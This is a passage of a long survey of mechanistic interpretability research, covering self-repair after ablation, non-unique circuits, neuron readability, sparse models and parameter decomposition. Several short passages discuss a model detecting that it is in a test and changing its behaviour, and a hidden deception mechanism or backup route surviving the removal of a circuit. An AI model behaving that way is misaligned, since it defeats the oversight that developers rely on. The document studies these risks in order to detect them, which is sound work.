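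Gong and colleagues also prove that it can be impossible to tell a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant part by measuring each part separately in the intact model. They instead measure every head before and after removing the name movers, and look for heads whose importance grows. This ranked a known backup above another randomly chosen head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. But the researcher has to know which heads to remove. When the team removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

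Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like repair is often a force that was there all along. Suppose one part of a model pushes towards the answer "true" and a later part pushes back against it. Removing the first part also removes the reason for the second to push back, so the second appears to come to the rescue. The researchers tested this by varying the first part's signal gradually instead of deleting it. They found that a later part's contribution roughly follows a straight line:

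E(λ) = own + γλ

The strength of the signal, λ, is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is neutral and −1 when it is reversed. "Own" is what the later part contributes when the signal is neutral, and γ is how strongly that part responds to the signal. For example, if own is 1 and γ is −3, the later part contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 when the signal is neutral. An ablation that neutralizes the signal would show a sudden gain of 3, even though the later part still follows the same rule.

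In four language models judging whether statements were true, 68 of the 81 later parts that the signal could reach had a reliable slope, and 52 of those 68 counteracted the signal. The weights alone predicted the strength of the response fairly well, but not its direction. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the rule, and all seven counteracted the signal.

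If this holds more widely, researchers can measure self-repair and allow for it. The evidence so far comes from narrow tasks, and in the four larger models the team chose parts whose output was connected with words for truth and falsity. The rule also fails when the signal goes far beyond its normal range. Until researchers can predict self-repair in general, a developer who removes a circuit for some harmful behaviour cannot assume that the behaviour has gone. Barez and colleagues give the example of a safety report that describes a deception circuit as completely removed although a backup route has taken over.

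### Many explanations for one behaviour

Even when ablations work as intended, they may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible explanation instead of stopping at the first good one.

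They began by looking for circuits and then interpreting them, as most researchers do. They found 85 circuits, each a sub-network that computed XOR perfectly on its own. For each circuit, they listed every consistent way to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR. There were about 536 readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all.

They then worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and checked whether both still gave the same output. They tried only two of the 56 XOR formulas they had listed for a network of this depth. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network's neurons.

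As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because this left less spare capacity, but the reduction levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

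These are still toy networks, and XOR has only four possible inputs, so many different explanations can agree on all of them. Language models have to handle far more varied tasks. However, *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits can change substantially when researchers replace their examples with equivalent ones, and it cites work in which paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits found in transformers. An unstable circuit is a poor basis for any claim about the model. The paper proposes a method for guaranteeing that a circuit stays stable under such changes, though a stable circuit may not be the only correct one.

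Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists can describe the same motion in Lagrangian or Hamiltonian terms, which use different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and they don't regard this as a failure of mechanics. Having two circuits as explanations would be just as harmless if both predicted the same network behavior in every possible case. The danger is that they could match on every test researchers have run but predict different behavior on an untried input. One remedy is to require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify any omission by experiment. This would rule out many of the rival circuits but make the explanation much longer.

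### Behaviour spread over thousands of steps

Most methods for finding circuits explain why a model produced a single token. Barez and colleagues write that it is still hard to identify and summarise the computations behind a behaviour that spans many tokens. Current models may reason at length before they act, so much of what a safety researcher would want to understand is behaviour of this kind.

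If a model writes 10,000 tokens before deciding to delete a file, and the pruned attribution graph for each token has 300 nodes, explaining that one decision involves roughly three million nodes.

Models also usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so a second attempt at the same task may go differently. A full explanation would have to cover the paths the model could easily have taken as well as the one it took. When the model searches the web or runs a program, part of the explanation is outside the network, in the results it gets back.

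Many newer models are also harder to study because they use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each activation to a few small networks out of a larger set, sometimes 256 or more. When researchers change an activation to test its effect, they may also change which experts the model uses later, and they then have to separate the two effects.

Long behaviour could still be explained in principle, because the same weights produce every token and a full account of them would apply at every step. Many steps may also reuse the same few mechanisms, in which case the work would grow much more slowly than the number of tokens. But researchers would still need a way to combine thousands of small explanations into a statement such as "the model deleted the file to hide a mistake", which a method that explains single tokens does not provide.

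### Two hundred thousand pages

Even if researchers overcame all of these problems, the explanation of a model with a trillion weights would be 100 million words or longer, according to the 2023 estimate described earlier. At 250 words a minute, reading it would take about 6,700 hours, or more than three years of full-time work.

The estimate depends on three guesses. The first is that each weight holds one bit of information. Developers store weights with more bits than that, and nobody knows how many matter. The second is that each word carries ten bits. The third, and most important, is that human concepts can make the explanation up to a thousand times shorter than the model. If they made it only a hundred times shorter, reading it would take 67,000 hours, and if ten thousand times, 670 hours. The shortening also depends on the network using concepts that people have or could learn. Barez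 and colleagues cite work suggesting that natural language may be unable to describe some of a model's internal computations faithfully. A network full of such computations would need a longer explanation, or one that is not in words.

Even the pessimistic figure doesn't rule out a complete explanation. A hundred people could read 100 million words in less than two working weeks if each took a different part. But on almost any assumptions, the explanation would be too long for one person to have in mind all at once. Producing and checking the text, which the estimate doesn't cover, would probably take more work than reading it, and so would noticing when something on page 12 changes the meaning of something on page 150,000. AI systems might do much of that work, but people would then have to decide how far to trust them.

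### Can a detailed account also be short?

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability is based on a mistake about what kind of thing a neural network is. It classes AI models as complex systems, which have huge numbers of parts connected by many weak, nonlinear links. Scientists rarely explain such systems from the smallest parts upward. For example, meteorologists don't track individual molecules, and psychologists don't add up every neuron's contribution to a thought.

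They also see a conflict between detail and brevity. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph, less than a kilobyte. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model could do the same job. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, who similarly said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian, programmers would have solved the problem long ago. Shortening an explanation leaves out unusual cases, where many of the risks are.

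This is a convincing argument against a short, complete explanation. But an explanation could be much larger than a kilobyte and still much smaller than a terabyte. The 100-million-word explanation would take up about 125 megabytes, thousands of times less than the model, and people could look up the parts they need. The point about unusual cases still holds, because anyone who relies on a summary has to trust that it left out nothing important.

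The comparison with other complex systems is less convincing. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, and that biologists are not discouraged by their harder task. Researchers can record every activation and repeat an experiment exactly, which meteorologists cannot do with the atmosphere. An AI agent that browses the web is not a closed system, but the network inside it still computes each set of probabilities deterministically. Potts accepts that present methods may not be good enough and treats the scepticism as a reason to look for better ones.

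Neural networks are hard to understand because they are complex, even though researchers can measure everything about them, including the training process. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* accepts this but argues for optimism because simple regularities appear despite the complexity. For example, different networks often develop similar internal representations. With the right mathematical scaling, researchers can also choose the learning rate (the size of each training step) on a small model and use it on a much larger one, without knowing what any individual weight does.

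That is good evidence that people can understand important things about very large networks, but not that they can understand everything. These researchers want a theory that deliberately gives up detail for insight, and they compare a theory of everything in a network to a map the size of the world. Their theory would also aim for accurate predictions about average cases, not the worst-case claims that Olah hoped for. They expect mechanistic interpretability to supply some of the missing detail, as biology does alongside physics. Hendrycks and Hiscott could accept most of this. They favour studying patterns of activity across many neurons, and mainly disagree about whether working upward from circuits adds enough to be worth the effort.

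### Predicting a model without running it

*The limited upside of interpretability* argues that advanced AI systems will probably not allow shortcuts in predicting their behavior. Astronomers, by contrast, can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every moment in between. The paper borrows the idea of computational irreducibility from ecology: for some systems, no simplified model gives the future state, and the only way to find it is to let the system run. The quickest way to predict a complex agent would then be to run it in the environment where it will act.

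The essay cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from individual neurons upward, as a warning, and describes it as a failure. Neuroscientists boycotted the project early on because they considered it premature. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because researchers can copy a network's weights, while neuroscientists can't read off the connections of a living brain. According to the essay, this difference should speed progress only moderately.

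A commenter named Erik accepted that nobody can predict exactly what a highly capable system will do without running it, but argued that a rough understanding can still be useful. Someone who roughly understands AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, can predict that it will win without knowing its next move. Similarly, researchers might find that a model is checking whether it is still in a test environment, and that its behaviour changes when they alter the result of the check. The essay's author remained somewhat pessimistic and preferred to make experiments safer by isolating the system, much as virologists handle dangerous viruses in secure laboratories.

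Irreducibility, then, limits exact forecasts more than it limits understanding. The essay allows that a detailed causal account may be possible with enough time and computing power, and the ecologists it quotes note that people can often explain a complex system's behaviour afterwards. No one has shown that neural networks are irreducible in every respect that matters, and ARC's method for wide random networks is a small example of the kind of shortcut the argument casts doubt on. Running the model also has limits, because no one can try every input.

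### Ruling out everything else

The commenter on Gao's essay raised the problem of hidden structure. Even if researchers fully explain how a model produces an honest reply, a dishonest mechanism elsewhere in the network might take over in other circumstances. Better summaries and faster readers would not solve this problem.

Research on self-repair makes this a practical worry as well as a philosophical one. Gong and colleagues prove that a part can be inactive whenever researchers measure it in the intact model, yet take control when something else changes. A similar problem arises when researchers study an imperfect copy in place of the model. If they find no deception circuit in a transcoder's version of the network, the original may still contain one, because two networks can produce the same outputs by different means. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report only what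 their search covered, for instance that they found no deception circuit among the parts with the top 10 per cent of attribution scores.

The hidden-structure argument shows how much a guarantee would require and that a partial explanation cannot provide certainty by itself, but it does not make complete understanding impossible. Researchers might not need to explain the whole network if they can prove that the unexplained part cannot change a particular answer by more than a certain amount. Barez and colleagues suggest looking for a mathematical limit on how far a model's computation can differ from that of its more interpretable copy. Without such a limit, a small error in the copy could still lead to a large error in the conclusion.

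The same survey describes incompleteness, poor scaling and unreliable control as "open challenges but not fundamental barriers", and points to work on better units of analysis and more efficient ways to find circuits. A later chapter suggests that translating a network into terms humans can interpret inherently loses information, and that nobody understands the original network well enough to tell how much. Both statements can be true if a barrier means something that stops progress, since explanations can keep improving while some information is lost. But not knowing how much is lost is a serious barrier for a developer who wants to rule out a rare and dangerous behaviour.

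## Are the neurons of large models readable after all?

Several of these obstacles come from sparse autoencoders, which researchers adopted because single neurons seemed impossible to read. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they were mistaken and that most neurons in modern language models are readable as they stand. If he is right, researchers can study a network directly instead of training a second one to approximate it, and they needn't worry about what the approximation leaves out. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, so he is partly correcting himself.

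### The cat, the car and the dogs

The case against neurons as readable units began with two findings in InceptionV1. One neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In one circuit, a car feature seemed to spread from one layer into a set of dog-detecting neurons in the next. Olah and Cammarata took this circuit as a sign of superposition, in which a network stores features in overlapping combinations of neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it.

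Cammarata now rejects both interpretations. He says the first neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. He also reports that no later neuron uses the dog circuit's combination, so there is little point in storing it. The dog circuit is the only example of its kind he has seen, and he knows of no other in print.

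Cammarata's retraining experiment is stronger evidence than either rereading. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained the network with later architectural improvements, which engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn, and kept its size and training data the same. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of last-layer neurons in the new version are easily interpretable. If so, a shortage of neurons can't be why the original ones were hard to interpret, because the new version has the same number. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general, while the large ones had separate neurons for particular kinds of car.

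This is strong evidence against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1's last layer, though Cammarata judged the neurons himself. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the last layer of an image classifier feeds directly into a list of named categories, so its neurons are more likely than most to match things people have names for. Superposition also remains possible in general, since Elhage and colleagues produced it in their toy models.

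### How a neuron grows offshoots

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron first detects one feature and then adds related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might call these features unrelated. Cammarata says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. When he retrained InceptionV1 with its original, messier architecture and followed the least legible neurons he could find, they too had added related features.

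If networks packed features together arbitrarily, a researcher who knew one of a neuron's functions could infer almost nothing about the others. When some functions are offshoots of others, the researcher can at least trace the connections, but this is easier in hindsight. Someone who knew only that a neuron detected "iy" would be unlikely to predict that it also detected "do it yourself". Safety researchers need to predict what a neuron will do on inputs that nobody has tried.

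People are also good at finding connections after the fact. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. They argue that interpretability has the same problem, because many of its methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each finding against an explicit alternative. Cammarata's records of training help because it is much harder to imagine a neuron's step-by-step growth from "iy" to "diy" than a resemblance between cats and cars.

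### Ninety per cent of what?

Unlike the ReLU neurons described earlier, each neuron in many recent language models computes two numbers from the residual stream, one of which acts as a gate. Its activation is the product of the two, so it can be negative as well as positive. The neuron then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the stream, so a negative activation pushes the stream in the opposite direction from a positive one. Negative and positive activations may also occur on quite different text. A neuron's two poles are its positive and negative sides.

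Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3.

These figures depend on several choices. The most important is how weak an activation to count. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so counting weak activations gives it more jobs, though related ones. Another choice is whether to count similar idioms in two languages as one job or two. The tools also make mistakes. One used only the text before each activation, and so recorded unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron when it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".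 About 97 per cent of the neurons in the samples that Cammarata examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were small and he considered only strong activations. He included an overall score because early reviewers wanted one, and he warns against taking it as precise.

The essay contrasts the audit with two results from 2023. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* reported a median neuron score of 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about the neuron. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent overstates the improvement, because the models, the tools and the scoring all changed. Anthropic's model had a single layer with 512 neurons. Applying the new tools to the 2023 models would show how much of the improvement comes from the tools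 rather than the models.

### Predicting when a neuron will fire

Goodfire published a more technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) looked for three ways the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, might be unreadable.

Most of what a neuron contributes comes from its strongest activations, which are also the easiest to describe. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the experts to zero on every pass through the model, its loss rose by only 2.9 per cent.

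A neuron might also have too many roles to list. Tigges and colleagues traced which parts of the model drove each neuron and which parts used its output, then grouped the neuron's activations into "modes" by role. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode that a short label would leave out.

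Finally, descriptions might be too vague to predict anything. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a description of each, and the researchers gave the descriptions to another model to test:

- Using a description, the model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the comparison was with random text.
- It could also simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting the simulation for an ablated neuron repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired.
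- It could write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last result is the most impressive, because a wrong description would probably not lead anyone to such text. The first is weaker than it sounds. If a neuron fires in one passage out of a thousand and the model is wrong about 5 per cent of the others, it would raise about 50 false alarms for every real case. Random text is also an easy comparison, since a passage about Denver is easier to tell from a random passage than from one about Utah. The 73 per cent figure comes from a measurement close to the test Leo Gao proposed, in which predicted activations replace real ones, but it applies to single neurons and strong activations. Small errors could add up across thousands of simulated neurons.

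### Checks from outside Goodfire

Goodfire sells interpretability products and services, so it gains if people believe that models are readable. It also has ties to the largest AI developers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as pilot assessors that will independently evaluate the company's models for alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The assessors will work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under protocols that cover conflicts of interest and cool-off periods. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire, which Anthropic backs. The outlet's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,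 took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during the talks. These ties don't make the results wrong, and anyone can download the Qwen models and repeat the tests.

Other researchers had already found neurons more useful than their reputation suggested. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computations as sparse autoencoders do, and used neurons to trace circuits.

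*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but their answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. An automated description of what activates the neuron did not mention the name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

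Goodfire's choice of model may have made its numbers look better. Herbst, Wermter and Lee found in *The Expert Strikes Back* that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are consistently less polysemantic than those in dense models, and the gap grows as the router uses a smaller share of the experts. Cammarata, however, describes the two types as roughly similar.

The most direct check so far is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by inneratom-ai. It repeats the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. Larger models in each of the four dense families needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

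| Family | Sizes compared (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

If each neuron in the largest Gemma model had a ten-word description, the descriptions relevant to a single token would total nearly three million words, or about 190 hours of reading. Explaining one answer may take far fewer neurons than preserving all of a model's predictions. Still, the trend is toward larger models being harder to explain.

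inneratom-ai also points out that Goodfire left one expert, which is always on, out of the count. Goodfire kept 7.8 per cent of the neurons in the other experts, but including the always-on expert raises the share to about 18 per cent, or 12 per cent if all the neurons compete in one ranking. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. A simple clustering method that sorted the same tokens made the neurons look almost as selective. The same may not be true of the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

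### How 90 per cent and 0.01 per cent can both be right

The essay's critics responded before the companion paper appeared. According to the news summary, Chris Potts of Stanford, who had earlier defended interpretability against sceptics, called the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of ARC estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

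The companion paper partly answers Potts, because it contains measurements and predictions. It does much less to answer Hilton, who makes a different point. The 90 per cent is the share of neuron poles that someone can label. A label describes what a neuron responds to, or what it adds, but not how the network combines it with other neurons to reach an answer. Suppose one neuron responds to Dallas and another to Texas. We can't tell from the labels whether the first activates the second, or which neuron has more influence on the answer when a third pushes the other way.

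Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer, so labelling two neighbouring layers takes 28,672 descriptions. But neurons in the first layer could influence neurons in the second through about 205 million pairs, or roughly 7,000 pairs for every description. That count leaves out attention and the effects on more distant layers. Most pairs probably matter very little, and good labels may help researchers guess which ones do matter, but they would still have to check those guesses. The model's 458,752 neurons also write to a residual stream with only 4,096 numbers per token, so their outputs must overlap there even if each neuron has a clear meaning.

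Hilton's figure is plausible if understanding has to meet a standard like ARC's. ARC has not yet met that standard for a network with 432 weights, even though it knows what several of the network's neurons do. Neither percentage is precise, and the first is not progress towards replacing the second.

Labels can be useful on their own. Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons chosen by their meaning helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

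### A test that would separate the two views

inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of the 90 per cent claim. It could confirm every label without showing how much the labels explain. A better test would ask people or AI agents to predict what happens when researchers interfere with the network.

The agents would use ordinary text to finish their descriptions of the neurons before researchers chose a new prompt and a set of neurons to switch off or force on. Using the descriptions and the weights, but without running the model, a predictor would say how the model's answer will change. It would have to foresee self-repair, in which other parts of the model compensate for the altered neurons. A second predictor would get only the prompt and the list of altered neurons, and a third would get descriptions shuffled among the neurons. If Cammarata's optimism is justified, the first predictor should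 do much better than the others and keep its lead as researchers alter more neurons at once. If the descriptions miss most of the computation, that lead should shrink quickly.

The prompts used to test descriptions matter too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that a theory should be judged by its predictions in unfamiliar situations and suggests several: patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, tokens known to cause odd behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Descriptions that work on ordinary text but fail in these situations would be little help in finding behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances.

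## Can models be built to be understood, or can AI agents do the explaining?

Labelling every neuron would not explain the connections between them. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains why even a perfect list of features would not solve this. Because features overlap in the residual stream, the weights can contain a strong connection between two features that never interact on real text. These "interference weights" are useless or harmful to the model's behaviour, but they look like part of a circuit.

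Researchers have tried to get around this by training models with few connections and by splitting an existing model's weights into simpler pieces. Both methods produce far more parts than people can study by hand, so AI agents are beginning to explain them.

### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring sign, and set the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix had the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7 and only two could be kept, 0.9 and −0.7 would stay. A zeroed weight can return, because the next step still adjusts it and may make it large enough to keep. The number of weights kept falls gradually during training, until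 only about one in a thousand is nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept across many neurons.

The team then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string of text with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node in the network an on-off switch. A node is a neuron or one of the channels that carry information into and out of neurons and attention heads. Switching a node off fixes it at its average value over all the training data. In a second round of training, they adjusted only the switches to find the fewest nodes that could still do the task well.

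For closing strings, 12 nodes and 9 connections are enough to do the task almost perfectly:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head at the end of the string looks back for the first neuron's signal, which leads it to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's value from there to the end of the string. A positive value makes the model write a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

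A circuit that decides whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two gives better evidence that the researchers understood something. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages the detector's signal over all the text so far, so a list inside another list gives a higher average than a plain one. Gao and his co-authors realised that this method should fail on long lists. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which is less than a single bracket gives in ten. The model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers also fooled it by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. They used the mechanism to predict a failure on new inputs, which is what safety researchers want from an explanation.

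On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those the same pruning method found in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. But the researchers worked out only three of them by hand, at about a day each, and chose those three because they looked simple. Knowing the task in advance also helped a great deal. The four main parts of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so someone might have found the nine that matter without knowing the task. The six channels in the simplified bracket circuit have 283 connections, and parts left out of the researchers' explanation add another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without examples of the task, which a developer looking for a behaviour nobody has thought of would not have.

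Sparse training makes a network's units easier to understand without relying on an imperfect copy of the network. It does much less to shorten a full explanation. Gao and colleagues also accept that their ablations are weaker evidence than causal scrubbing would be. The main obstacle is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. Cheaper computing would not close this gap, since it makes ordinary models cheaper too. The team also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and doesn't expect sparse models of this kind ever to reach the frontier.

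Sparse models could still help researchers understand larger models. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* suggests that studying an interpretable GPT-1 would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. The OpenAI team hopes to continue up to the level of GPT-3, and to find patterns in these models that also occur in frontier ones. Finding such patterns depends on sparse and ordinary models solving problems in similar ways. Their shared failure on long lists is weak evidence that they do.

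### Bridges to an ordinary model

The same team also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one directly. They trained the sparse model together with a series of "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations before each attention layer and each MLP. Training rewarded accurate translation, as well as correct predictions when the computation started in one model and crossed a bridge to finish in the other.

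To test this, the researchers gave a four-layer ordinary model some code containing a double-quoted string. In the sparse model, they changed the channel for quote type as if the string had opened with a single quote. They then translated that change across the bridge, and the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quote. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect.

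These results show that a bridge can translate a meaningful change in one model into the other, but they are far from showing that the two models compute their answers in the same way. The researchers note that each bridge can be seen as a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary is the sparse model's activations. Bridges therefore bring back the problem that sparse training had avoided, because anything lost in translation is missing from the explanation.

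For frontier models, the proposal is to train a bridged sparse model on a narrow range of important text, such as cases of deception or refusal. This would take far fewer resources than explaining everything, and it seems to be the use of sparse training most likely to reach a frontier model soon. But it would not explain what the model does on other text, and someone has to decide in advance which text might reveal deception.

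### Taking existing weights apart

Parameter decomposition takes an ordinary trained model and splits its weights into pieces, so that each piece ideally does one simple job. The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, was impractical because it needed too much computing and was too sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that scales better. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), from Goodfire, developed that version further and applied it to a whole language model.

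These later versions write each weight matrix W as a sum:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece UVᵀ measures how strongly one pattern, V, is present in the incoming activations and outputs another pattern, U, in proportion. Δ is whatever the pieces leave out, and training keeps it small. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that overlap in superposition.

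The pieces have to meet four conditions. Together with Δ, they must add up to the original weights. As few of them as possible should be needed for any one input. Each should be as simple as possible. The model's output should stay the same when researchers remove the unneeded pieces in any combination, wholly or partly.

The last condition is stricter than a test that removes all the supposedly unneeded pieces at once. If one piece adds 3 to an answer and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, so both would seem unneeded under that test, even though removing either one alone changes the answer. Thousands of pieces have too many combinations to try, so the stochastic version turns unneeded pieces down by random amounts, and the 2026 version also searches for the combinations that change the answer most.

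Researchers can check such methods on toy models whose mechanisms they already know. Parameter decomposition has recovered mechanisms that overlap, need several dimensions or do not line up with individual neurons, heads or layers. The stochastic version recovered them better than the original, and it also found induction heads in a small transformer trained on an artificial induction task.

By April 2026, Bushnaq and co-workers had applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They split 24 of its matrices, which together hold about 28 million weights, and left out the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. They ended up with about 10,000 pieces in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for each token.

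How much of the model this explains depends on which pieces the researchers keep. With all the pieces at full strength, the decomposed model predicted text as well as the original had after 82 per cent of its training. When they turned the unneeded pieces down at random, that figure fell to 27 per cent. When they kept only the needed pieces, it was between 8 and 12 per cent, depending on the cutoff for counting a piece as needed. These lowest figures matter most, because an explanation can be short only if it leaves out the unneeded pieces. They are similar to the 10 per cent for the autoencoder in GPT-4, though that autoencoder replaced one layer of a very large model and these pieces replace every layer of a tiny one.

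The decomposition did worse under a deliberate search for damage. After 20 steps of searching, the decomposed model's predictions differed from the original's by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence, and after 160 steps they differed by 25. So some combinations of the supposedly unneeded pieces can badly damage the output. The researchers argue that complete resistance to such a search would not necessarily be desirable, but they also say the decomposition is "clearly not at all robust" to the longer searches.

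The method seems to solve two of the problems with sparse autoencoders and transcoders. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed between half and four times as many pieces as in their main experiment, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The transcoders they tested for comparison split features further whenever they were allowed more. Parameter decomposition also applies to attention, which attribution graphs leave unexplained. In this model, one pair of pieces makes several attention heads attend to recent tokens, and deleting the pair's contribution removed that behaviour from all of them. Researchers who studied the heads one at a time would have described the same mechanism several times.

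A model with a trillion weights is about 15,000 times larger than this one. Parameter decomposition needs no specially trained model and works on any architecture, so it has a better chance than sparse training of explaining an existing frontier model. Nobody has yet shown how its accuracy changes with model size. The method has progressed quickly, from toy problems to a small language model in a little over a year, but it still needs to produce many more pieces and much more accurate ones.

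### Letting AI agents write the explanations

Ten thousand pieces are already too many for a small team to study closely. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, had a language model write the explanations and an automatic test score them. Their method explains one weight at a time:

1. Set the weight to zero and record where in a body of text the predictions change most.
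2. Show those passages to a language model, which writes 100 short programs. Each program is a guess about when the weight matters, such as "after words for speaking".
3. Set the weight to zero again, but restore it wherever the program says it matters. Most of the lost performance should return.
4. Restore it everywhere else instead. Very little should return.

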